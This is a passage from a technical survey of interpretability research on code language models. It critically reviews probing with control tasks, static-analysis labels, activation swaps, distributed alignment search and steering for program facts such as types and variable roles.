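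Drori mostly replaced the removed activations with zeros, which gave smaller circuits, and he acknowledges that using averages might have been more faithful. Replacing activations with zeros also did badly in Geng and colleagues' comparisons, so Drori's results don't refute the Python circuits. His results matter most for the variable-type circuit, for which Gao and colleagues report no predicted failures like those for the brackets.

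Researchers can avoid pruning by studying what each weight does across all kinds of code. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) set one weight at a time to zero, recorded where the model's predictions changed, and had a language model write a short Python function describing those places. They then tested the function on new text. It passed if restoring the weight only where the function returned true undid at least 75% of the damage, and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%.

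| Model | Non-zero weights with a reliable description |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse Python model | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse story model | 9.6% |
| Drori's ordinary story model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary language model | 0.4% |

Sparse training makes a large difference, but about 85% of the sampled weights in the Python model still had no short description that passed. The descriptions that did pass cover only when a weight matters, not what it contributes to the computation.

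## Probing pretrained code models with static-analysis labels

Many studies train probes on ordinary pretrained code models using labels from static analysis. The labels are facts about the programs, but the mechanisms inside the models are unknown. The probes often score highly, but the scores are hard to interpret. Code is repetitive and programmers choose names that hint at what a variable holds, so a probe can reach the right label in many ways.

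### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe for types might find type information in the activations, or it might only memorise which type usually goes with each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much a probe can do by memorisation alone. They probed the language model ELMo for parts of speech, and for the control task they gave each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags at random and kept that tag wherever the word appeared. A probe can predict these tags only by memorising them word by word. The equivalent for code would be to label every `total` as type 3 and every `x` as type 7, regardless of what they hold.

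| Probe | Parts of speech | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer, 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer, 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes are equally accurate on parts of speech, but the one with 1,000 units could have achieved nearly all of its score through memorization. Its 97.3% accuracy is therefore weak evidence about ELMo.

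The activations are the same in all three rows, so selectivity depends on the probe as well as the model. Comparing layers by selectivity can also be misleading. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but lower selectivity (26.0 against 31.4), perhaps because individual words are easier to identify in the first layer.

*Probing via Prompting* (2022) questions the assumption that activations contain nothing about the random labels. Its probe is a prompt trained for the model instead of a separate classifier. This probe looked the most selective in the paper's other tests, yet it predicted random labels with 74.48% accuracy, possibly because the activation identifies the word and the word determines its random label.

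Probes memorise even more effectively on code. In *Interpreting Pretrained Source-code Models using Neuron Redundancy Analyses*, Sharma, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained linear probes on CodeBERT, an early code model, to sort Python tokens into 44 kinds. Accuracy was 99%, but it was 77% on random labels, so selectivity, the difference between the two, was only 0.22. Many tokens, such as the equals sign, have only one possible label. They then kept only names, keywords, strings and numbers, took the training programs from web development and the test programs from machine learning, and removed every token that appeared in both. Accuracy fell to 91% and accuracy on random labels to 23%, which raised selectivity to 0.68.

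Most of that rise is automatic, because the probe cannot have memorised random labels for tokens that are absent from the training data, and guessing among four kinds would give about 23%. The 91% on tokens the probe had never seen is more informative, though spelling may explain part of it, since strings usually have quotation marks and numbers have digits.

### Types

Gorgone and Carcassi (2026), in *TypeProbe*, went further and removed telling names from the start. They generated 90,000 examples in each of three forms: Java, Python with type annotations and Python without. All three contain the same underlying programs, but each has its own random names and values. The variables have one of eight types: string, boolean, integer, floating-point number, or a list of one of these. Every example defines two functions and leaves a gap where the program calls one of them, as in this simplified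 case:

```python
def f_q(u):
    return u * 2 + 1
def f_k(v):
    return len(v)
m = 417
r = f_____(m)
```

The missing function is `f_q`, because `len` fails on an integer. Gorgone and Carcassi gave such programs to two open models, CodeLlama-7B and SantaCoder-1.1B. They trained linear probes on the activation from which the model predicts the missing name, with separate probes for the type of the argument (`m`), the type of the result (`r`) and which of the two functions is correct.

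The table shows selectivity for CodeLlama, first with random names and then with misleading ones. In the misleading version, each variable name contains a wrong type, and each function name contains a wrong return type.

| What the probe predicts | Maximum | Python without annotations | Python with annotations | Java |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argument's type | 87.5 | 84 → 61 | 86 → 64 | 87 → 74 |
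| Result's type | 87.5 | 44 → 32 | 83 → 69 | 91 → 80 |
| Which function | 50 | 12 → 4 | 47 → 40 | 50 → 43 |

These numbers are not comparable with Hewitt and Liang's. Gorgone and Carcassi gave every example its own random label instead of one label per word, so the control task has no pattern to memorise. The control probe scores at chance, which is 12.5% for eight types and 50% for two functions, and selectivity is simply accuracy minus chance. A selectivity of 84 for the argument's type means an accuracy of about 96.5%, and 12 for the function means about 62%. (The 91 for Java results exceeds the maximum, so either the control probe fell below chance there or the figure is wrong.)

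Gorgone and Carcassi argue that this control is a reasonable substitute because the names and values in their examples don't recur from one example to the next. The control does check that the probe isn't scoring by memorising individual examples, but it can't rule out a recurring clue, because random labels are unrelated to any clue. In the example above, the digits in `m = 417` reveal that `m` is an integer. A probe that detected only digits without a decimal point would classify this argument correctly, while accuracy on the control would stay at chance.

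Such a probe would still be reading a correct program fact, because the spelling of a literal value determines its type, but it would not be evidence that the model can derive a type through several steps. The probe for the function tests that better, because without annotations the model has to work out from each function's body what the function accepts. The score on that probe is close to chance, and SantaCoder's is even closer, at 4.

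The result's type seems to fall in between, but a probe might score 44 without distinguishing between the functions. Suppose the activation encodes both return types and the probe picks one at random. It will pick the right function half the time, and it will also be correct when it picks the wrong function but both return the same type. If the two return types are independent and all eight types are equally likely, the expected accuracy is 1/2 + 1/2 × 1/8, or 56.25%, close to the measured accuracy of about 56.5%.

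Misleading names lower the accuracy for the argument's type from about 96.5% to 73.5%. A probe that relied on the names alone would get almost every answer wrong, so the activations must also reflect the code. The names in the ordinary programs were random, so relying on them would not have helped the probes. The drop therefore probably comes from the model, whose activations change when a name contradicts the code. SantaCoder's accuracy falls less, from 85% to 76%.

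Gorgone and Carcassi also tested each probe on a language it was not trained on. For the argument's type, CodeLlama's Java probe scored 73 on Python without annotations, and its Python probe scored 47 on Java. SantaCoder's scores were 64 and 73, respectively. Since the two languages write lists and declarations differently, the probes can't depend entirely on notation specific to Java or Python. They could still depend on what the languages share, such as digits and quotation marks. Misleading names also hurt transfer, lowering CodeLlama's Java-to-Python score from 73 to 39.

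### Declarations and nullable values

*Beyond Syntax* (North, Atapour-Abarghouei and Bencomo, 2025) studies how models process explicit declarations of a variable's type in Python, Java and Go. In Llama 2 7B, Pythia 2.8B and GPT-J 6B, it identifies attention heads that always attend most strongly from a variable's name to the word for its type, in all three languages. Probes with one hidden layer predicted the type perfectly from the outputs of these heads. Probes on the full activation just after the heads transferred between languages with 72% to 100% accuracy.

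North and colleagues then set the heads' outputs to zero. The Python probes' accuracy on Python fell to between 30% and 55%, depending on the model, while the Java probes' accuracy on Java stayed between 85% and 98%. They suggest that Java variables leave other clues in the activations, or even that the models translate all code into something like Python. A simpler possibility is that zeroing the heads produces activations unlike those the probes were trained on, and that this affects the Python probes more. The test also measures only the probes' accuracy, not whether zeroing the heads changes the code the model writes.

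The abstract of *Beyond Syntax* also mentions function scope, but the experiments cover only types, and North and colleagues leave scope to future work. Scope would make a good test because two functions in a program can use the same name for different variables, and a probe that only recognised the name could not distinguish those variables.

Nullability has the same advantage. A nullable value is one that may be missing, which Python represents as `None`:

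```python
v = ages.get("Ann")
show(v)
if v is not None:
    print(v + 1)
```

`get` returns `None` if the table has no entry for Ann, so `v` may be `None` where the program passes it to `show`, but it can't be `None` in the last line. The variable is the same in both places but the correct label differs, so a probe needs information about the surrounding code to predict it.

In 2025, the team at dmodel tested how well models of several sizes, at several stages of training, complete 15 short programs involving nullable values. The models learned to satisfy many of the Python type checker's local requirements before they learned how nullability flows across a program. An internal representation of nullability emerged as model size and training time increased, and the team trained a probe on this representation to classify each variable read as nullable or not.

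The team argues that models must understand nullability because they can write code that handles it, but this doesn't quite follow. A model that has often seen `is not None` after a call to `get` could reproduce the pattern without representing which values may be missing. Copying could also explain why models learn the local cases first, since local patterns are the easiest to copy. Longer flows are better evidence, but 15 programs can cover only a few.

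### Syntax trees and flow graphs

Before these studies of single facts, researchers mostly asked whether probes could recover the whole structure of a program. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Unveiling Code Pre-Trained Models*, probed seven models for syntax trees, which show how expressions and statements nest, and for three graphs of how a program runs. The summing function `f` contains all three kinds of link:

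| Graph | Example in `f` | Reason for the link |
|---|---|---|
| Control flow | Loop header → `total = total + x` | The addition can run directly after the header |
| Control dependence | Loop header → `total = total + x` | The header determines whether the addition runs |
| Data dependence | `total = 0` → `return total` | The returned value may come from this assignment |

Ma and colleagues extracted the graphs from Java and C/C++ programs with the static analyser Joern. They trained a probe with hidden layers on the activations for two pieces of code to predict whether a link connects them. They scored the probe by Matthews correlation, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. Syntax scored above 0.7, mostly in the early layers. In their charts, control dependence scored roughly 0.75 to 0.85, data dependence 0.55 to 0.7 and control flow only 0.25 to 0.5.

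Ma and colleagues conclude that models capture control flow poorly. But some of the tasks are easier than others to solve from the plain text. A statement that depends on a condition is usually inside that condition's braces, and two statements with a data dependence usually share a variable name. The raw scores don't show how much of each result comes from such clues.

The larger models, StarCoder and CodeLlama, did not do much better than the small ones. Ma and colleagues suggest that the larger models have learned the relations but encode them in a form that is harder to observe. That may be true, but it makes the claim that a model has learned the relations difficult to test, because no score can count against it if even a low one is taken as a sign of less visible learning.

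*A Critical Study of What Code-LLMs (Do Not) Learn* (Anand, Verma and colleagues, 2024) criticized several common practices in this research. Attention studies usually ignored weights below 0.3, which discarded more than 99.5% of them. With that cutoff, the heads that matched the syntax tree most precisely were often just attending to the next token. Probing studies also assumed that models encode program structure linearly. Instead of training a classifier, Anand and colleagues grouped the activations of token pairs into clusters that each contained only one label, then checked which cluster new pairs fell into. The method usually needed more clusters than there were labels, which they took as evidence that the encoding is not linear.

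In the last layers of eight models, this method detected 84% to 94% of true data-flow links between variables, but it also reported a link for 29% to 43% of the pairs that had none. As in circuit finding, if true links are rare, most reported links would be false.

The results for syntax were worse when one token was a keyword and the other a name. GraphCodeBERT's accuracy at predicting the distance between such tokens in the syntax tree fell from 79% for the closest pairs to 49% for the most distant. Anand and colleagues argue that models therefore lack the information to follow a program's flow, and that this could be a fundamental limitation of transformers. This conclusion no longer holds for newer models, since Gemini 3 Pro scored 99.4% on fresh inputs in Spiess and colleagues' test.

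The argument also relied on an odd choice of program fact, distance in the syntax tree. The distance from `if` to `ready` is 2 in `if ready:` and 3 in `if ready == done:`. These numbers depend on how the parser builds the tree, so a model could evaluate both conditions correctly without representing either distance. A model could therefore understand the code and still score low.

### What a variable is for

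*Do LMs Know What Variables Do?* (Vasson, Ognev and colleagues, 2026), the most careful of the newer studies, combines static-analysis labels with several checks on surface features of the code. The labels are eleven variable roles from research on how people understand programs. A "gatherer" accumulates values, as `total` does in `f`, and a "stepper" moves through a predictable series, such as 0, 1, 2. Both may use addition, so a plus sign doesn't distinguish them. Rules built on Joern assigned at least one role to each of 1.7 million variables in 126,926 real source files.

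For the main test, Vasson and colleagues paired each variable that has a role with a similar one that lacks it, in the same language and with the same kind of declaration. They trained linear probes on five models with 2 to 12 billion parameters. The probes gave a variable with the role a higher score than one without it about 91% of the time. For every role and model, the probes beat classifiers that saw only the variable's name or only the preceding code, though sometimes by a small margin. For variables that keep the best value so far, such as a running maximum, the probes had an average precision of 0.95, compared with 0.90 for the code classifier.

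Two further tests change the program. The first gives the variable a neutral name but keeps its role. This lowered the probes' ranking score by only 0.6 to 1.7 percentage points, while the name classifier fell to chance. The second keeps the name but removes the role. In `f`, for example, changing `total = total + x` to `total = x` would leave `total` holding only the latest item. The probes ranked the original above the edited version in 81% to 88% of pairs, compared with 75% for the code classifier.

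The probes were much worse at classifying whether an edited variable still had the role. At the thresholds chosen in advance, they classified 68% to 71% of the edited variables as having it. The edit lowers the score, but usually not enough to bring it below the threshold. The surrounding code still looks like code that accumulates something, and the probes seem to respond to that as well. A study that reported only the ranking would miss these false positives.

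The results also depend on which token's activation the researchers read. At the variable's own token in the changed statement, the probes ranked 50% to 59% of the edited pairs correctly in one of the layers tested, little better than chance. These models process tokens from left to right, so the activation at the first `total` in `total = total + x` can't reflect what follows the equals sign. At the end of the statement, the probes ranked 79% to 92% of the pairs correctly. A researcher who probed only the variable's token might have concluded that the models don't represent the role.

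Vasson and colleagues also tested sparse autoencoders, which rewrite an activation as a combination of a few features. The best single feature for a role did considerably worse than a probe on the full activation. Probes on the complete reconstruction ranked 4 to 12 percentage points fewer edited pairs correctly than probes on the original activation, so the autoencoders lose some of the information about what a variable does. The static labels are also incomplete, because a variable counts as lacking a role whenever the rules fail to detect it.

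### Shortcuts in code and their remedies

| Shortcut | Example | Remedy | What the remedy leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tokens with only one label | `=` is always an operator | Test on tokens absent from training | Spelling patterns, such as quotation marks |
| Telling names | `is_done` holds a boolean | Neutral, random or misleading names | Comments, values and other names |
| Keywords near the variable | `None` beside a nullable value | Matched programs that share the keyword; transfer to another language | Clues that both programs or languages share |
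| Copied programs | One function in two repositories | Keep all copies on the same side of the split | Copies that the search missed |
| Unequal labels | Nearly every program compiles | Balanced pairs | Other differences within a pair |

Names are probably the hardest of these to remove, because models themselves rely on them. Sharma, Pungliya and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Latent Concepts in Code Language Models*, grouped the activations in CodeBERT's last layer into 350 clusters. Most tokens shared a prefix in about a third of the clusters and a suffix in nearly a third. Renaming can change a model's answers, as it did for Gemma, and *On the Lexical Superstition of Large Language Models for Code Comprehension* (2026) reports the same instability. If a probe's accuracy falls after renaming, the probe may have relied on names, or the model itself may have processed the code less well.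 Gorgone and Carcassi could partly separate these explanations because the names in their ordinary programs were random.

Even when matched programs contain the same keyword, other surface clues can make them easy to tell apart. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) compares prompts that use a keyword normally with prompts that contain it in a string, a comment or a variable name. For 24 Python constructs, linear probes distinguished the two with 97.6% to 99.7% accuracy in all 28 layers of Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. The keyword can't explain this accuracy, since both sets of prompts contain it. But the probes do as well in the first layers as in the later ones, which suggests that they need little more than a nearby quotation mark or comment sign. A property that required analyzing the program should be harder to decode from the early layers.

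Copies of the same program are common in public code, so a probe can appear to generalise when its training data included the test programs. Vasson and colleagues kept identical files, and the near-copies they detected, together when they split their data. Generating programs avoids copied repositories but produces less varied code.

Imbalanced labels are easy to overlook when the researcher doesn't choose the programs. *Latent Programming Horizons in Coding Agents* (2026) probes models while they edit software and finds that every program property it tests can be decoded well above chance. The probes also transfer between two sets of tasks. But in one set, more than 92% of the programs compile, so a probe that always predicted successful compilation would be right more than 92% of the time.

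A control task can also test whether a probe relies on a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trains probes to predict whether pasting an activation from a model's written reasoning into another run will recover the answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations from the same position the same random label, which measures how well a probe can identify position. Another shuffles the real labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes at the main layers did better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, so they do not rely on position alone.

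The same design would also work for variable names. A researcher could shuffle the type labels among variables with the same name, such as `data`, and check whether a probe does better on the real labels than on the shuffled ones. This would rule out more alternative explanations than a control on which the probe scores at chance by construction. To test whether the probe itself computes the answer from a record of the program, she would need a control closer to Jin and Rinard's, which alters the meanings of instructions.

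Technical errors can also lower a probe's score. Gorgone and Carcassi first ran CodeLlama with software that split the marker for missing text into four ordinary tokens instead of encoding it as the single special token the model uses. They found the mistake after reviewers asked about tokenisation, and correcting it improved the probes' accuracy. Without the correction, they would have underestimated what CodeLlama represents, and no control task would have revealed the error.

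### Decodable, but not shown to be used

With these precautions, a probe can show that a program fact is decodable from certain activations, and sometimes that names and keywords don't explain the result. Researchers can also use the probe to find which layer and token to examine. An accurate probe may be useful as a detector even if nobody knows what the model does with the information.

A high probe score doesn't show that the model uses the fact. *From Brewing to Resolution* (2026) points out that a trained probe may recover an answer that the model's own remaining layers cannot. Wilam's probes scored above 97% even for constructs where switching off the associated groups of neurons had no measurable effect. Those groups had fewer than about 20 neurons, so they may have been too small to matter, or the information may have been spread over other neurons.

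On Python without annotations, a linear probe can read the argument's type from CodeLlama's activations almost perfectly, but it identifies the correct function only slightly better than chance. Perhaps CodeLlama represents the type but fails to work out which function accepts it. It might also encode the choice of function in a form that a linear probe cannot read, or the type might be a by-product of processing the number and play no part in the choice. To separate these possibilities, a researcher would have to change the type in CodeLlama's activations and see whether the model calls a different function.

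## Intervening on program variables in pretrained code models

An interpreter can compute a program's correct output even after a researcher changes a variable halfway through the run. This makes programs well suited to interventions. If some group of activations holds the variable, swapping those activations should produce one particular answer, and any other answer counts against the hypothesis. This program is short enough to work through by hand:

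```python
a = 2
b = a + 3
print(a * b)
```

The base program prints 10. For the source run, a researcher changes the first line to `a = 4`, so `b` is 7 and the program prints 28. She then copies the activations that she thinks hold `b` from the source run into the base run. To find out what the model should now answer, she pauses the interpreter after the second line of the base program, sets `b` to 7 and lets it continue. The program then prints 2 × 7 = 14. If the model still answers 10, the swap had no effect. If it answers 28, she probably moved `a` or the finished product as well.

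An answer of 14 isn't conclusive evidence that the activations hold `b`, because they might instead hold a copy of `a` on its way to the second line. Replacing 2 with 4 in that line alone also makes `b` equal to 7. A source program with `a = 4` and `b = a + 5` distinguishes the two hypotheses. Its `b` is 9, so moving `b` should give 2 × 9 = 18, while moving the copy of `a` should still give 14.

However well she chooses the programs, a swap can combine values that never occur together in the unedited base program, such as `a` = 2 and `b` = 7. The model may handle that combination badly even if she swapped the right activations.

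### Decodable before usable

Chen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *From Brewing into Resolution*, used a swap of this kind to find out when a model can use an answer that a probe can already decode. They generated 24,300 short Python programs in six families: passing a value along, arithmetic, conditionals, function calls, loops, and the same loops written out line by line. Every answer is a single digit. They tested 16 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. One matched pair of programs starts with `a = 3` and `b = 4` and applies this update four times:

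```python
a, b = b, a + 1
```

The two variables go through (4, 4), (4, 5), (5, 5) and (5, 6), and the program returns `a`, which is 5. One version has the line in a `for` loop, and the other repeats it four times.

The prompt ends where the model has to give the digit. Chen and colleagues took the activation at that position after every layer and tested it in two ways. First, they used a linear probe to try to decode the answer. Second, they pasted the activation after the same layer into a new run, whose prompt contained the question but none of the code, and ran the remaining layers. Without the paste, the model favours the digit 1 on this prompt, so they subtracted the scores of an unpasted run from those of the pasted run. Both tests could also return "none of the ten digits".

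In the main model, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the probe first succeeded on average 10.7 layers, or about 38% of the model's depth, before both tests succeeded at the same layer. Across the 16 models, this gap ranged from 24% to 42% of depth. The main model's average excludes the third of the programs on which the model never passed both tests at the same layer. The gap can't be negative, because the later point also requires the probe to be correct.

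The average gap stayed around 10 layers when Chen and colleagues required two or three correct layers in a row. This requirement reduces the effect of early lucky guesses, which could widen the gap because the probe has 28 chances to predict the right digit out of ten. They also checked the second test in two ways. First, they kept the original prompt and only blocked attention from the question to the code after a given layer. Accuracy rose and fell across layers in nearly the same way (a correlation of 0.978). Second, they tried three different stripped prompts, with a correlation of 0.971. The result therefore doesn't depend on one choice of wording or on moving activations between runs.

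### Is the second test too strict?

Both checks also remove the model's access to the code, so they can't show whether removing it is fair. In a normal run, the later layers can still attend to the program. An activation that contains part of the answer and a pointer to the rest may be usable there, but it would fail a test without the code.

This seems to happen. On 8,255 programs, the main model never passed both tests at the same layer, yet it answered 1,460 of them (17.7%) correctly. Uniform guessing would get 10%, although the answers are not evenly distributed. Where the probe had succeeded at some layer, the model still correctly answered 41.1% of the programs that only pass a value along, but only 10.6% of those with function calls. Looking back at the code should help most when the task is to copy a value.

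The subtraction also makes the test stricter. Among these 1,460 correct answers, the second test gave the right digit after the last layer only 28.4% of the time. No layers remain at that point, so the pasted activation should produce exactly the same scores as the normal run, and the failures must come from subtracting the stripped prompt's scores or from the "none" option. For instance, if the answer is 1 and the stripped prompt also gives 1 a high score, the subtraction can put another digit ahead. Chen and colleagues suggest instead that the other answers depended on the original code. When they left out the subtraction, the answer still tended to become decodable before it became usable in all 16 models, but it became usable at a different point.

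A separate experiment provides evidence of a real change between the two points. Chen and colleagues pasted activations into another neutral prompt, without subtracting anything, and let the model answer with any token. Activations from before the joint success gave the right answer 3% to 18% of the time, depending on the task and layer, while those from the layer of joint success gave it 20% to 44% of the time. The activation therefore becomes more usable, but most pastes still fail. The safest reading of the 10.7-layer gap is that a probe can find the answer well before the activation alone is enough for the remaining layers to produce it. During that gap, the model may already be using the activation together with the code.

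Looped and written-out programs became decodable at about the same depth, but the written-out ones more often failed to reach the second point. To find the cause, Chen and colleagues took pairs in which two variables change together and copied outputs of late feed-forward blocks from the looped run into the written-out one:

| What they copied | Gap in the right answer's score closed | Wrong answers corrected |
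|---|---|---|
| Feed-forward outputs, layers 25 and 26 | 82.6% | 13 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output, layer 26 | 59.8% | 1 of 70 |
| Attention output, layer 26 | 10.9% | 0 of 70 |
| Feed-forward output from an unrelated program, layer 26 | 29.5% | 0 of 70 |

They conclude that the late feed-forward blocks strengthen the answer more in the looped version. The comparison with an unrelated program is a weak control because that program may have a different answer. An unrelated program with the same answer would show whether the copied output carries something specific to the loop or only the digit.

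### Steering a wrong type back to the right one

Steering adds the same vector to every run, whereas a swap carries values from one run to another. In *Understanding How CodeLLMs (Mis)Predict Types with Activation Steering*, Lucchetti and Guha (2024) applied steering to StarCoderBase models with 1 and 7 billion parameters. The models had to fill in missing type annotations in real Python and TypeScript files.

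They started with annotations that the model predicted correctly and edited the program without changing its meaning until the model made a mistake. The edits rename variables, rename types or remove other annotations. In one file, changing the parameter name `config` to `__tmp0` made the 1-billion-parameter model predict `Repository`, a type it had made up, instead of `dict`. For each layer, Lucchetti and Guha then averaged the difference between the two runs:

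```
steering vector = average of (activation before the edits
                              − activation after the edits)
```

They added the vectors at five neighbouring layers while the model processed other edited programs, all of which it had originally got wrong. The table shows how many of the Python predictions became correct:

| Edit | 1B: steering | 1B: random vector | 7B: steering | 7B: random vector | 1B: vector from TypeScript |
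|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rename variables | 24% | 17% | 20% | 11% | 24% |
| Rename types | 90% | 10% | 84% | 7% | 85% |
| Remove annotations | 48% | 20% | 49% | 11% | 38% |
| All three | 36% | 16% | 50% | 10% | 27% |

The vector is the same for every program, so it can't encode which type a particular variable has. That information must still be available in the model after the misleading edit. The transfer from TypeScript to Python also suggests that the vector isn't tied to one language's notation, though transfer is only partial for some of the edits. With all three edits, the TypeScript vector corrects 27% of Python predictions, compared with 36% for the Python vector. On TypeScript predictions, the Python vector corrects 34% and the TypeScript vector 51%.

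The experiments don't establish Lucchetti and Guha's conclusion that the models have a causal mechanism for predicting types that works across languages. They show that adding a vector changes a model's output. To show that the model normally uses such a mechanism, they would also have to show that its own activations vary along the vector's direction and that its correct predictions depend on that direction. The vector might instead counteract a side effect of the edits. For example, if renaming types makes a model favour the unfamiliar new names, a vector that makes those names less likely would correct many mistakes without changing how the model works out the type. This would also explain why steering works so well for renamed types but hardly better than a random vector for renamed variables in the smaller model.

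Removing the direction from runs in which the model predicts correctly would better test whether the model normally uses it. If the predictions stay correct, the model doesn't need the direction. Researchers could also swap only the component along this direction between two programs whose variables have different types and check whether the predicted type changes to match.

### Searching for the variable's subspace

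Swaps require the researcher to know where the variable is. Copying individual neurons may fail even when the model represents the variable perfectly well, because a variable can be spread over several neurons that also hold something else. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, illustrate this with a network that returns true if both of its inputs, *p* and *q*, are true. With 1 for true and 0 for false, its two hidden units are

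```
h₁ = 0.94p − 0.34q
h₂ = 0.34p + 0.94q
```

and it answers true if *h₁ + h₂* is greater than 1.8. Take (false, true) as the base and (true, true) as the source. Moving *p* from the source should make the answer true. But moving *h₁* gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, so the network answers false. The right thing to move is the combination 0.94*h₁* + 0.34*h₂*, which equals *p* exactly. Moving it gives a sum of 1.88, and the network answers true.

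Distributed Alignment Search (DAS) finds such combinations by training. It looks for *k* perpendicular directions in activation space, the columns of a matrix *R*, and swaps only the part of the activation that lies along them:

```
new activation = h_base + R Rᵀ (h_source − h_base)
```

The program determines the answer that each swap should produce. DAS trains *R* to make the model give that answer and leaves the model itself unchanged. IIT, the method behind InterpBench, instead fixes the location of the variable and trains the network. DAS is usually scored by interchange intervention accuracy, the share of swaps after which the model gives the expected answer. In the original method, the researcher chooses the subspace size *k*. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) introduces Boundless DAS, which learns *k* along with *R*.

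Interventions can achieve perfect accuracy even when the variable is misdescribed. Geiger and colleagues trained one network to evaluate `(w == x) == (y == z)` and used DAS to find subspaces for the two inner comparisons with 100% accuracy. They could not break these subspaces down into representations of the separate inputs, so the network seems to store the results of the comparisons. They also got 100% accuracy on a language model that judges whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal", but the supposed "implies" variable turned out to consist of representations of the two words. Swapping both words' representations also changes the relation between them, so the interventions worked even though the model had not stored the relation as a separate variable.

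### Positions, answers and carried digits

The second track of MIB compares DAS with other ways of locating variables in pretrained models. Mueller and colleagues write down a simple algorithm for each task and test whether swapping a proposed set of features has the effect the algorithm predicts.

For two-digit addition, the algorithm carries the one. In 17 + 25, the last digits add to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. In 30 + 47, the carry is 0. Moving the carry from the second sum into the first should therefore change 42 to 32. For multiple-choice questions, the algorithm first finds the position of the correct option and then looks up its letter. To separate these two variables, Mueller and colleagues use a source question with a different correct position and different letters. Moving the source question's position into the base question should produce the base question's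 letter at that position, while moving the source question's letter should produce that letter.

The table shows the average accuracy over layers, with the best layer in brackets. Muratore and Mathis (2026) added the random baseline in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*.

| What the swap replaces | Position, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Gemma-2 2B | Carry, Llama-3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 26 (26) |
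| Whole activation | 44 (77) | 29 (35) | 35 (45) |
| Selected neurons | 63 (84) | 33 (43) | 47 (58) |
| Selected sparse-autoencoder features | 51 (65) | 32 (44) | 38 (55) |
| Subspace found by DAS | 77 (93) | 31 (35) | 54 (65) |

DAS does best overall, and sparse-autoencoder features are no better than plain neurons. DAS has an advantage because it can use the predicted answers to build the subspace it needs, while the other methods use them only to choose among existing features. The arithmetic figures are less certain than the rest because versions of the MIB paper report different values. Muratore and Mathis used the version they could reproduce.

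The carry scores are hard to interpret because DAS may have failed to find the carry, or these models may not use a carry at all. A model could estimate the sum, compute its last digit separately, and combine the two.

Other methods have since improved on these baselines. According to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*, one team made significant gains with low-dimensional and non-linear projections, though more flexible projections also make it easier to fit a variable that isn't there. The features that *From Directions to Regions* (2026) finds without supervision consistently beat the unsupervised baselines and often compete with the supervised ones.

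### Whose answer should the swap produce?

When a model is wrong, the program's correct answer can mispredict the effect of swapping internal values between inputs. For example, if the model represents 17 + 25 as having no carry, copying that value into its computation of another sum should also copy the mistake.

Muratore and Mathis tested this on science questions with four options. They trained one subspace to transfer the correct answer from the source question and another to transfer the model's own probabilities for the four options. On 111 test pairs in which Gemma-2 2B had answered the source question wrongly, the subspace trained on the model's probabilities transferred the model's answer 85.9% of the time, compared with 72.1% for the one trained on correct answers. On MIB's score, which rewards the correct answer and excludes questions the model got wrong, the subspace trained on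 correct answers scored slightly higher, at 71.45% against 70.03%. An interpreter's answers are therefore the right training targets for testing whether a model implements the program, but targets taken from the model's outputs work better for locating the values it holds.

Conversely, a subspace can control the answer but provide no information about whether the answer is right. Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, asked two models to judge programs they had written, answering only "Yes" or "No". They used DAS to find six directions that determine this verdict. In three of the later layers they tested in OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-20b, swapping these directions produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time.

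Campos and colleagues then trained a probe on the same six directions to predict the verdict, and used the probe's confidence to estimate whether the verdict was correct. On programs in a new language, this estimate scored between 0.52 and 0.58, where 0.5 is chance, and did no better than estimates from probes on random directions. The probe did better at two earlier layers, even though the swaps there worked only 54% to 64% of the time. But in Qwen3-Coder-30B, even the subspaces with 95% swap accuracy remained informative about whether the verdict was correct.

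The result for gpt-oss is less strange if we distinguish the model's answer from the correct answer. Campos and colleagues trained DAS only on programs that the model had judged correctly, so the two variables always agreed during training. A subspace near the output that encodes only the choice between the words "Yes" and "No" would therefore pass the swap test perfectly.

### Variables that the model may not keep

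A program often suggests an obvious variable for a task, but a model can manage without it. In 2023, Stefan Heimersheim and Jett Janiak described a circuit for completing Python docstrings, the comments that document a function, in a small pretrained model with four attention layers and no feed-forward blocks. Given this text, the model should continue with `mode`:

```python
def load(self, path, size, mode):
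    """open the file

    :param path: where it is
    :param size: how much to read
    :param
```

A programmer might solve this with a counter that records how many parameters the docstring has covered. The circuit instead finds the last documented name in the function's first line and copies the name that follows it. The two methods give the same result as long as the docstring follows the order of the parameters. If the docstring began with `size`, the second parameter, a counter would select `size` again, while the circuit would select `mode`. A researcher who looked only for a counter would probably conclude that the model had no mechanism for the task.

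*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines a larger case. Each text lists the objects in seven boxes, then gives instructions such as "Put the watch into Box 1" or "Remove the jar from Box 2", and ends with a question about the contents of one box. A program would keep a table of all the boxes and update it after every instruction. Tang and colleagues looked for such a table in CodeLlama-13B and Llama-3.1-70B.

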